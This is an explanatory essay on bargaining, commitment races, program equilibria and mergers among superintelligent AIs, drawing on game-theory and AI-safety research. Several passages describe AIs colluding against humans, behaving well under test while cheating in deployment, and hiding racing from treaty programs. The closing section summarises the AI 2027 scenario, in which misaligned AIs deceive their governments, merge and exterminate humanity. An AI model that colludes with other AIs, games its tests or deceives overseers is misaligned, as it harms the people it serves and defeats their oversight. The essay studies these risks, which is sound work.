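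Verifying intentions doesn't help much when power is shifting. In the two-year example, A openly expects to demand 19 next year, and reading A's mind would only make B more certain of this. A needs a way to commit itself to demanding less. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and an AI could similarly accept a limit on its computing hardware. AIs might also make binding promises through code that others can read, or merge, which would leave no separate party to break a promise.

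These tools could therefore prevent many of the wars that start from a mistaken estimate. They would do less to prevent wars caused by a change in power, unless AIs can also bind their future selves. AIs that can make binding promises can also make binding threats.

### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo generalised this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of who did what in the past. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat itself, so it gains by committing itself before the other side does.

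In the original example of the energy site, A might bind itself to fight unless it gets 18.9. If B learns of this in time, its best reply is to accept the remaining 1.1, since war is worth only 1 to B. If B instead binds itself first to concede no more than 17.1, A's best reply is to accept. If each binds itself before learning what the other has done, they end up at war, although both would have preferred any split in the range. This can happen even when one commits earlier, if the other has not yet learned of that commitment when it makes its own.

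A superintelligence might see this danger and still commit itself before thinking carefully. Kokotajlo argues that thinking takes time, during which an agent may learn of a rival's commitment and have to yield. Both agents do better if they learn more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other. An AI might therefore commit while it is still fairly ignorant, which is how the irrevocable early threats that Clifton warned about could arise.

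Even commitments that aren't greedy can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

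The two rules can differ considerably. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of hardware, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 10 units, but B can use only 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, since 5 × 5 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, so A gets about 6.7 and B about 3.3. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each thinks it is asking for no more than its fair share, but together they need about 11.7 units and there are only 10.

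An AI can soften this clash by rejecting unfair offers only some of the time. If A proposes to keep 6.7 units, B can accept with probability 0.74. A then expects slightly less than 5, so it doesn't gain by asking for more than B considers fair. If A asks anyway because it sincerely believes its own rule is fair, they still reach a deal about three times in four. The parties can also use a safe Pareto improvement, which means changing in advance how they would carry out a conflict so that it does less damage and neither is worse off. But these remedies also have to be in place before the AIs adopt harsher policies.

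Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem is. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, but Kokotajlo thinks AIs could make drastic commitments more easily, by changing their own code, and may have less to fear from retaliation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic, arguing that an AI can escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that if both sides race and their commitments clash only slightly, the proposed solution could keep the clash from growing into a disaster. It is still unknown whether commitment races have a good general solution.

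### A superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev

Stefan Torges applies these ideas to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, but they came close to it. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to prevent a war, because some obstacles to agreement have little to do with bargaining skill.

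One obstacle is the bargaining problem. If two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, neither choice is more rational than the other, and if both insist, they spend the evening apart. The parties may also begin with different assumptions about each other. One leader may think a threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff, and both may be reasonable.

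Torges thinks that AIs from different developers would be especially likely to clash in these ways, because each would have learned to bargain with partners like those in its own training. A rough human parallel comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students are usually 42 to 48 per cent, whereas those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People can evidently learn different standards of fairness from their surroundings. This is only suggestive evidence about AIs, which might be able to study each other's standards before making an offer.

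If the AIs tried to agree on a common rule for bargaining, they would have to bargain over the rule, because each rule favours one of them, and then over how to choose it. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". An AI could avoid the problem by accepting any offer that leaves no mutual gains unused, but the others would exploit it.

Those who expect smarter agents to avoid such losses can reply that almost any rule is better than war. In the hardware example, A and B could toss a coin to decide whose rule to follow. A would then expect about 5.8 units and B about 4.2. B could hold out for a coin that favoured its own rule, but it would risk 4.2 units to gain at most another 0.8. Before the coin toss was proposed, B was risking 3.3 units to gain 1.7. So A and B could in theory argue indefinitely, but their reasons to continue get weaker. A fair coin is also what Thomas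 Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to both sides. AIs that learned from the same human writings would probably recognise many of the same ones.

This reply is convincing for AIs that can still change their minds, but not for AIs that have already bound themselves or whose training has fixed their ideas of fairness. Torges acknowledges that reasonable agents may well agree on a common rule through discussion, and doubts only that developers will reliably produce such agents. The missile crisis supports both sides. Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach a settlement, but they had time to exchange messages, and neither had irrevocably handed the decision to a machine.

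Torges concludes that present-day developers should deal with the problem. They don't know which bargaining rule would favour their future AIs, so they have less to quarrel about than the AIs will. They could agree to train AIs with compatible ways of bargaining, or build a single system together. If Torges is right, greater foresight can make an agreement harder to reach, because each party can see exactly what it would be giving up.

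### Does greater capability bring cooperation?

A different argument starts from how developers build AIs. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls an approach "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of data that doesn't react to the AI. Developers train a model on existing text, tune it against a fixed measure of quality and test it on benchmarks that don't change in response. But once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it.

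The paper opens with an imagined evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Although each AI does its own job perfectly, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

Trivedi and colleagues also describe this mathematically. As an AI gets better at exploiting a pattern in others' behaviour, it gains directly but also gives them more reason to change that behaviour. If their changes hurt the AI enough, further training worsens its results in the real world even as its results on the old data improve. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the others respond, so the analysis shows only that greater capability can backfire.

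Greater capability may not let an AI predict how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues argue that past data can't show how the world will react to an AI that has never existed before, and that people may change their behaviour once they know what the AI predicts. If AI A is predicting AI B, it must also consider B's model of A, which includes A's model of B, and it has to cut off this series somewhere. Trivedi and colleagues compare the difficulty to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on any forecast that seems useful.

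Negotiators don't need to predict everything. Traders who can't forecast next year's prices still sign contracts, and two AIs could agree on a treaty without knowing how the whole economy would react to it. The conclusion Trivedi and colleagues reach covers only AIs built on solipsistic assumptions. In their limiting case, the AI can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment, which almost guarantees that it will cooperate badly. A superintelligence that far exceeds humans at negotiation would have to cooperate better than that. Their paper does give a good reason not to expect this skill to appear automatically as AIs improve at other tasks, and they recommend training and testing AIs among partners who adapt.

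Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a whole society reaches good outcomes. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating therefore count as a failure of cooperation, even though they coordinate very well at their customers' expense. Two superintelligences that agreed on the shut-out deal would be another failure of this kind.

Humans might also do badly if they bargained for themselves. In Fearon's model, the weaker side can get at most its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, plus whatever the war would cost the stronger side. In the original example, this gives B at most 2 + 1 = 3 out of 20. If an AI could defeat humans with probability 0.999 at a cost to itself of 0.02, humans could get at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 out of 20. Similarly, Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power because far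 more powerful AIs would have no more need to bargain with humans than people who step on anthills have to bargain with the ants.

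## Agreements between programs that can read each other

In Fearon's theory, a rising power can't commit to limiting its future demands, so its rival attacks while it still can. AIs may be able to avoid this problem, because an AI could show its rival the code that will make the decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which each player lets a computer program choose for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

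Suppose A and B run the race only once, and both submit this program: if the other program is identical to this one, restrain; otherwise, race. The texts match, so both restrain and each AI gets 3. If A switches to any program with a different text, B's program races, and A gets at most 2. The same is true for B, so neither can gain by switching, even though there is no second round to punish cheating and no court to enforce the deal. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

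The payoffs of the race are the same as before, but B's action now depends on which program A submits.

This program's weakness is that it compares texts and ignores behaviour. If A's version contains one extra space, both AIs race. They also race if B's designers wrote "if the two programs differ, race; otherwise, restrain", which amounts to the same policy. Two AIs that can talk beforehand could settle on a text, but this would be harder in a world of many AIs, built at different times by people who never consulted each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compared such a world to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

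### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will restrain when facing it. If it finds one, it restrains; otherwise, it races. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never restrains while its opponent races.

When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other will restrain, so both restrain. This outcome is less obvious, because each needs the proof before it will restrain and neither has an instruction to go first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail.

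The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. A consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, but when P is the statement that both FairBots restrain, the FairBots make the conditional true themselves because they act on proofs.

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then there is also a proof that B's FairBot restrains. A's FairBot finds it and restrains, and B's FairBot does the same. So P is true.
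2. Step 1 uses nothing but the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and restrains.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, both programs restrain". If L had a proof, the system could also prove that L is provable. The two proofs together would give a proof that both programs restrain, and the FairBots would act on it. So if L is provable, both programs restrain. This conclusion is L itself, so the argument proves L, and both programs restrain.

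FairBots can cooperate even when their wording, programming languages or proof systems differ. But a FairBot also restrains against a program that always restrains, even though it could get 4 by racing. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste and designed PrudentBot, which restrains only if it can prove both that its opponent will restrain against it and that its opponent would race against a program that always races. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it races against programs that always restrain. If AIs reasoned like this, they would cooperate with parties that can retaliate and exploit those that can't, including any humans who had lost their leverage.

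What a program does when it finds no proof also matters. Critch and colleagues compared FairBot with a program that restrains unless it can prove that the other will race. Two copies of this second program race against each other, even though it seems kinder than FairBot because it restrains by default and never takes advantage of a restrainer. A proof that they will race makes them race, so Löb's theorem applies as before, with "race" in place of "restrain". Critch and colleagues conjectured that the second program would restrain against FairBot while FairBot raced. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this for a specific proof system and checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

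The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that check every proof up to some number of characters will still restrain themselves if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Checking every string of characters would take impossibly long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. This works well for AIs whose designers expected each other's programs, but is less helpful for AIs that meet as strangers.

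### Programs that simulate each other

A simpler approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, they run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers an easy fix: with some small probability, the program exercises restraint without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

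Suppose the small probability is 0.05. A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, with a 1 in 20 chance of stopping at each level, so the chain runs for about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain chooses restraint, and each program above it copies the one below, so both AIs choose restraint.

A can't do better by racing. If A restrains itself with probability *p*, B's program restrains itself with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*. If A raises *p* from 0 to 1, it loses 1 point directly but gains 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 points because B's program becomes more likely to restrain itself. If A always races, it gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 points on average, compared with 3 if it always restrains itself.

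In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld agreed that the long back-and-forth is wasteful but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result. The main advantage of simulation is that A doesn't have to understand B. It may be impossible to prove anything interesting about an uploaded human brain, but anyone with the file and enough hardware could run a copy and watch what it does.

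Larger groups are more difficult. With three players, each program simulates two others, so with the same 0.05 chance of stopping, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, which leads to more than 600 at the tenth level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this a "hydra" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They overcome it by giving all the programs the same source of random numbers, so that their simulations can stop together.

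Proof-searching and simulating programs can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains. One proof-searching program restrains if it can prove "if I restrain, the other will too". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's simulator, which either restrains outright or copies the other program's action. The prover therefore restrains, and so does the simulator. So two AIs wouldn't need to use the same method to cooperate, at least in a game where it is obvious what counts as cooperating.

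### Which agreements programs can keep

Tennenholtz proved that programs that can read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Economists call results of this type folk theorems. The programs specify what everyone should do and a punishment for each player who submits a different program.

In the race, A can secure 2 even if B does its worst, which is to race. Programs can therefore enforce any pact worth at least 2 to each AI. For example, B might always restrain while A races 40 per cent of the time, which gives A 3.4 on average, B 2.2 and humans 2.2. Programs can also enforce the same pact with the roles reversed, or mutual racing. If the AIs can shut humans out, programs can enforce that deal, with payoffs of (5,5,0), as reliably as restraint.

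Readable programs address the enforcement problem but may make bargaining harder, because there are more possible agreements to disagree over. If each AI submits a program that accepts only that AI's preferred agreement, they may end up racing.

Selection might settle some of this. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. In a variant with ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. Restraint died out in the simpler population described earlier, whose members raced or held back without reading each other. Here, FairBot withholds cooperation from racers, so they can't spread at its expense. These results are encouraging for AIs that want to avoid a race,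 but the game has only one cooperative outcome and doesn't model effects on bystanders.

Humans are bystanders in the race game and submit no program, so nothing in the theorem protects their payoff. Companies already make conditional commitments of this kind. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on the theory of such commitments, gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. It cites earlier work in which these promises make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. A promise that looks like a favour to customers removes the reason to undercut, because rivals will match any cut at once.

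Including humans as players in the game might not help them much. The theorem would then guarantee them only what they could secure if every other player acted against them, which could be close to nothing in a world of superintelligences. The punishments could also hurt humans, since in this game an AI punishes a cheater by racing.

Humans would also be at a disadvantage because they are hard to read. As Critch and colleagues point out, programs like FairBot reward only cooperation they can verify, so an opponent whose code is too tangled to check gets nothing, even if it would have cooperated. A government's constitution and published laws make it partly transparent, but it can't hand over source code. AIs that trust only what they can check might cooperate with each other and treat humans as unreliable, without being hostile to them.

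### Secrets and threats

Code that others can read might also help when one side has private information. In the earlier example, only B knows whether it is weak or strong, and A's demand for 19 out of 20 starts a war if B is strong. Suppose B's strength comes from a plan of attack that, like Japan's in 1904, would lose its value if the other side knew it. B keeps the plan secret, they fight, and on average A gets 13 and B gets 5.

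DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied programs that reveal a secret only if the other program will respond acceptably. B's program could first check that A's program will settle for 14 after seeing a plan that works. B then reveals the plan and gets 6, so each side gets 1 more than it would by fighting. A weak B can't imitate this, because it has no such plan to show. But B also has to be sure that A won't use the plan next year, so the commitment must cover much more than one negotiation.

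The same openness makes threats more believable. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let one player pay to simulate the other before choosing. Simulation made better outcomes possible for both players when distrust of the simulated player was the only obstacle to cooperation, but it left both worse off in some other games. In the dispute over the energy site, where war is worth 17 to A and 1 to B, B could run a program that fights unless it gets 2.9. A may dismiss this as a bluff if it can't look inside B, but if it simulates B and finds that B would fight, its best reply is to give B the 2.9. If both AIs prepare such programs before reading each other's, they are in a commitment race.

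Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) introduces safe Pareto improvements, which make such clashes less harmful. Suppose two states leave another dispute to their AIs, each of which can demand the larger share or give way. If both demand the larger share, the result is a war that destroys everything at stake.

| | B demands | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
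| A demands | 0, 0 | 14, 6 |
| A gives way | 6, 14 | 10, 10 |

If each AI demands with probability 0.4, neither can gain by changing its policy. Each state then expects 8.4, and the chance of war is 16 per cent. Before the AIs choose, the states could agree that a clash of demands will lead to a limited contest, worth 4 to each, instead of war. They would also instruct their AIs to choose as if a clash were still worth 0. The AIs would demand as often as before, but each state would now expect 8.4 + 0.16 × 4 = 9.04. The improvement is "safe" because it leaves neither state worse off whatever the AIs would have done, so the states don't have to agree on how likely a clash is.

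The instruction is essential because, if the AIs took the milder clash into account, they would settle on demanding with probability 2/3, and each state would expect only about 7.3. Each state therefore needs to know that the other's AI is following the instruction, which again requires some way to read that AI.

Even then, the AIs clash as often as before. The loser of the limited contest has to accept the result, and different possible improvements may favour different sides. Bystanders would probably prefer a contest to a war, but the definition doesn't take their interests into account.

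### When the code is a neural network

The strongest reason to doubt all this is that today's AIs are neural networks, not readable programs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how these networks work as "still largely mysterious". A could give B all of its hundreds of billions of parameters, and B could still be unable to tell whether A would keep a treaty. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network.

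Superintelligences would presumably read networks better than humans do, but they would also be better at hiding things in them. No procedure can work out from the code what every possible program will do. This mathematical limit rules out a universal lie detector, but it doesn't stop two AIs that want a treaty from making themselves easy to check.

Swapping is a more basic problem, because even perfectly readable code is useless if A can replace it after B has looked. Duclaux and colleagues proved a precise version of this. Suppose that whatever program A submits, it could have submitted another that looks the same to B but does whatever A likes, and that the same is true of B. Then A can once again change its own action while B's stays fixed, so if neither side randomises over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, in which nobody could read anything. In the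 race, that means both AIs race.

Tests have a similar weakness. B might test A in thousands of simulated crises, but A can behave well in all of them and cheat in the real one if it can tell the difference. Oesterheld's simulator also depends on A behaving the same way inside a simulation as outside it, because otherwise A has no reason to restrain itself in the simulation.

Full transparency may not be necessary. Duclaux and colleagues also ran their eight programs with only partial information about which program they were facing. Programs that cooperated when they were at least 50 per cent confident of meeting a suitable partner could sustain full cooperation once the information removed 14 per cent of their uncertainty. For programs that required 80 per cent confidence, the threshold was 48 per cent, and at 47 per cent every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty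 needed complete transparency. The exact figures come from one small set of programs and one measure of transparency, so they are weak evidence about real AIs. The sudden change between 47 and 48 per cent is more interesting because it suggests that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation altogether.

### Substitutes for reading an AI's mind

An opaque AI could hand the decision to a short program that others can read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write strategies as ordinary code, read the other player's code and revise their own in response. The method worked in simple coordination games and in a small grid world where agents gather food together. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) independently tested language models in games where players can read each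 other's code.

A treaty between superintelligences that relies on readable programs would work only if each program controlled everything its owner could use to race. If one superintelligence runs a secret laboratory outside its program's control, it can keep racing there while the program follows the treaty perfectly.

Interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. If it succeeded, B could check A's intentions directly. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help AIs reason about each other, but in November 2026 they still listed the gap between their toy programs and large language models as a problem for future work. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, hoping that something like Löb's theorem also holds for evidence weaker than proof, which remains an open question.

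Hardware can help with swapping. A chip can sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running, so a distant party can check that nobody has replaced it. Some of Nvidia's AI chips can already do this. But in 2025 TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys these checks rely on, using less than $1,000 of equipment. A state that hosts its own AI has physical access, so rivals would need tamper-proof machines or inspectors on site. A fingerprint also shows only which program is running, so B would still have to understand that program. Tennenholtz's brittle program only has to check for a match, so it may be the easiest to use in practice.

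Some AIs might cooperate without inspecting each other, because they know they think alike. If A and B are copies of one model in the same situation, A can expect B to reach the same conclusion. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. In the race, suppose A expects B to match its choice with probability *r*, whatever that choice is. Restraint is then worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) to A and racing is worth 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*), so restraint looks better if *r* is above 3/4.

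Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way. Under causal decision theory, A should race, because its choice doesn't cause B's and it gets one point more by racing whatever B does. Under evidential decision theory, A should restrain, because restraint would be good evidence that B is restraining too. Even if the evidential view is right, the argument is much weaker for AIs with different designers and training, where *r* could be well below 3/4.

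*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that doesn't depend on this dispute. Each agent sees a single number that measures how different the other's policy is from its own, and cooperates if the number is low enough. A policy that secretly defects would raise the number and lose the other's cooperation. The paper proves that this method can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and simple machine-learning agents learned to cooperate in its experiments. Rival superintelligences would still need a way to measure the difference that both trusted and neither could manipulate.

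The most thorough alternative to deciphering an existing AI is to replace it. Wei Dai credits Tim Freeman with the idea that an AI, A, could prove to another, B, what code it runs by helping to build its own successor. A and B watch a factory build a machine that runs a program they have both read. A then transfers its resources to the machine and shuts down, and B can do the same. B must be sure that the factory built the machine as agreed and that A transferred all its resources. As of 2026, this is a thought experiment. Two AIs that could do this could also build a single successor to serve them both.

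## Merging several AIs into one

If two AIs can jointly build a machine they both trust, they could merge by letting it replace them. A merged company has to keep supervising managers and employees who have interests of their own, an expense economists call an agency cost. In the 2008 message to SL4, Dai based the case for merging on the idea that AIs could avoid this cost. The two AIs would build a third whose goal was a weighted average of theirs, then give it everything they knew and owned.

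The AIs would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. They would have to police a treaty for as long as it lasted, whereas a merger would leave no separate AIs to police. Suppose A and B face the race every year, and each gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If policing a treaty reduces each AI's payoff by more than 1 a year, both are better off racing.

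A merger would also help when power is shifting. In the two-year dispute over the energy site, A couldn't promise to accept a small share once it had grown stronger. If both AIs hand over their assets in the first year, A won't exist in the second year to demand more.

Either A or B could cheat during the handover by keeping its assets. To protect themselves, they could program the successor to serve only A's goals if B fails to hand over its assets, and only B's goals if A fails to. Neither would then lose by going first, provided the successor could use each AI's assets as well as that AI would have.

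### From two AIs to a singleton

If two AIs benefit from merging, the merged AI should also benefit from merging with a third, and so on. Dai therefore thought the process could end in a singleton.

Some minds may be unable to merge but able to change themselves. Dai suggested that a group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. This process might stop before it produced a singleton, because when only two groups remain, there is no third party left to check.

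The order of joining could also cause trouble. Suppose A, B and C are equally powerful, and each merger gives equal weight to the two sides. If A and B merge first and C joins later, C's goals get a weight of one half, while A's and B's get a quarter each. Each AI would therefore prefer to join last, so none may agree to merge first. Weights based on what each member contributes would remove this incentive, since C would get a third whenever it joined, but the AIs would first have to agree on how to measure contributions.

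### Why a weighted sum?

A compromise is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no alternative gives one party more without giving another less. Maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utilities produces an efficient compromise because each resource goes where it adds most to the weighted total.

Suppose A and B own two sites together. The first is worth 6 to A and 2 to B, and the second is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. If they split each site evenly, A gets 4.5 and B gets 3.5. A merged AI that weights their goals equally uses the first site for A's purposes and the second for B's, so A gets 6 and B gets 5.

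No other plan could give A more without giving B less. If one did, it would have a higher weighted sum, and the merged AI would have chosen it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) also proves the converse, that every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum, as long as the AI can choose between plans at random. On a graph with A's payoff on one axis and B's on the other, random choice fills in the gaps between the available plans, so the outer edge of the region of achievable payoffs has no dents. A straight line can then touch the edge at any efficient point without cutting through the region, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights.

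The weights also determine how much each AI gets. If A's weight is above 5/8, the merged AI uses both sites for A, and if A's weight is below 1/4, it uses both for B. A plan that gives everything to A is still efficient, as Critch points out, but B wouldn't agree to it. Each AI compares the merger with what it could get without merging, so an AI with a good chance of winning a war can insist on a larger weight. The weights are meaningful only relative to the scales on which the AIs measure their goals. If A doubled all the numbers on its scale, halving its weight relative to B's would lead to the same choices.

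Suppose A could get 7 without merging. A would then reject the plan that gives it 6, and B won't accept one that gives A both sites. With A's weight at exactly 5/8, the merged AI is indifferent about who gets the second site, so the designers could have it award that site to A with probability 1/3. A would then expect 6 + 3 × 1/3 = 7, and B would expect 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3. Dai's ten-sided die failed because a losing AI could attack anyway. Here the draw happens after the merger, when neither AI is left to dispute the result.

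But the merged AI's goals give it no reason to hold the draw, because it considers both results equally good. Its designers have to build in a rule that requires the draw. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, posted two months after the original message, Dai noted that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into another rational AI, yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Dai took this as a sign that the usual definition of rationality was too narrow.

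Merging doesn't remove the bargaining problem. As Critch notes, a party can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal, or by misreporting its beliefs. An AI might also change its own goals before the merger so that it would really find anything less than a large share intolerable. Inspecting its code would then show that the demand was sincere. The other AI could check its partner's training records to find its original goals, but a clever partner may have planned for that too.

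### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights are efficient only if the parties have the same beliefs. If they disagree about what will happen, both can expect to gain from a bet. Critch proved that an efficient merged AI has to settle such bets by shifting its weights. It uses A's beliefs to judge how good each action would be for A, and B's beliefs to judge how good it would be for B. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the AI has observed.

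Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are two thirds and one third. If the event doesn't happen, the same calculation uses 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and the weights become one quarter and three quarters.

Both parties prefer this arrangement beforehand because each expects a weight above the 1/2 it would have under fixed weights. A estimates that it has a 0.8 chance of a weight of 2/3 and a 0.2 chance of a weight of 1/4, which averages about 0.58. B also estimates its own average weight at about 0.58.

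In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but they do best to program the robot to give the whole cake to whoever is right. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, instead of the 20 from sharing. No fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. If the weights instead start equal and shift towards whoever predicted correctly, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and she gets all of it.

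Dai's original proposal was to average the two AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. For Alice and Bob, that would produce a robot that thought red and green equally likely and cut the cake in half. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents fixed weights as the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs, the case covered by an older theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Superintelligences that shared all their evidence might come close to having the same beliefs.

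If they didn't, one of them could soon lose nearly all its influence. After ten events that A had each given a probability of 0.8 and B had each given 0.4, A's weight would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times B's. Humans who negotiated a share in a merged AI's goals would presumably forecast worse than superintelligences, so their weight would shrink with almost every observation unless they adopted the AIs' forecasts or insisted on fixed weights. Fixed weights would be inefficient by Critch's definition, but much safer for the party that expects to forecast worse.

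Critch and Russell were mainly interested in two countries that could either share one powerful AI or race to build their own. They hoped a better way to divide control would make sharing more attractive. But both countries would still exist after the bets were settled, and the loser might no longer want to honour the arrangement. Two AIs that had merged could not change their minds in this way, because neither would still exist separately.

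### Consensus-1

The best-known description of such a merger is in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States relies on an AI called Agent-5 and China on one called DeepCent-2, both superintelligent and secretly misaligned. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries hand the AIs more and more of their armies and industry.

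In one ending of the fictional scenario "AI 2027", the American and Chinese AIs propose in 2029 to end the arms race by together designing a successor, Consensus-1, that will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States replaces the chips that run its AI, Agent-5.

According to the scenario, the two sides could make such a replacement without trusting each other. If one country backed out after replacing 30 per cent of its machines, it would have to fight those machines as well as all of its rival's. It could hide a few data centres, but the treaty would require its own new infrastructure to find them. This protection is weak at first, when few machines have been replaced, although neither side has given up much by then. The method also requires that people or AIs can reliably give a superintelligence a chosen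 goal. According to the scenario, this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences.

Consensus-1 carries out a real compromise between the two misaligned AIs. Because neither AI's goal gives any value to humans, a weighted sum of the two doesn't either, whatever the weights. At first people enjoy a generous basic income, cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, while Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of winning. Then it needs the land where people live for its factories. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, uses drones to hunt down the survivors, and stores scans of the victims' brains. The merger prevented a war between the AIs, but it also removed the only rival that humans might have turned to for help.

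The AI Futures Project's later scenario has a different Consensus-1. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in several countries, but would probably lose a war against the United States and its AI, Elara-3. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. All three AIs continue to exist, so this isn't a complete merger.

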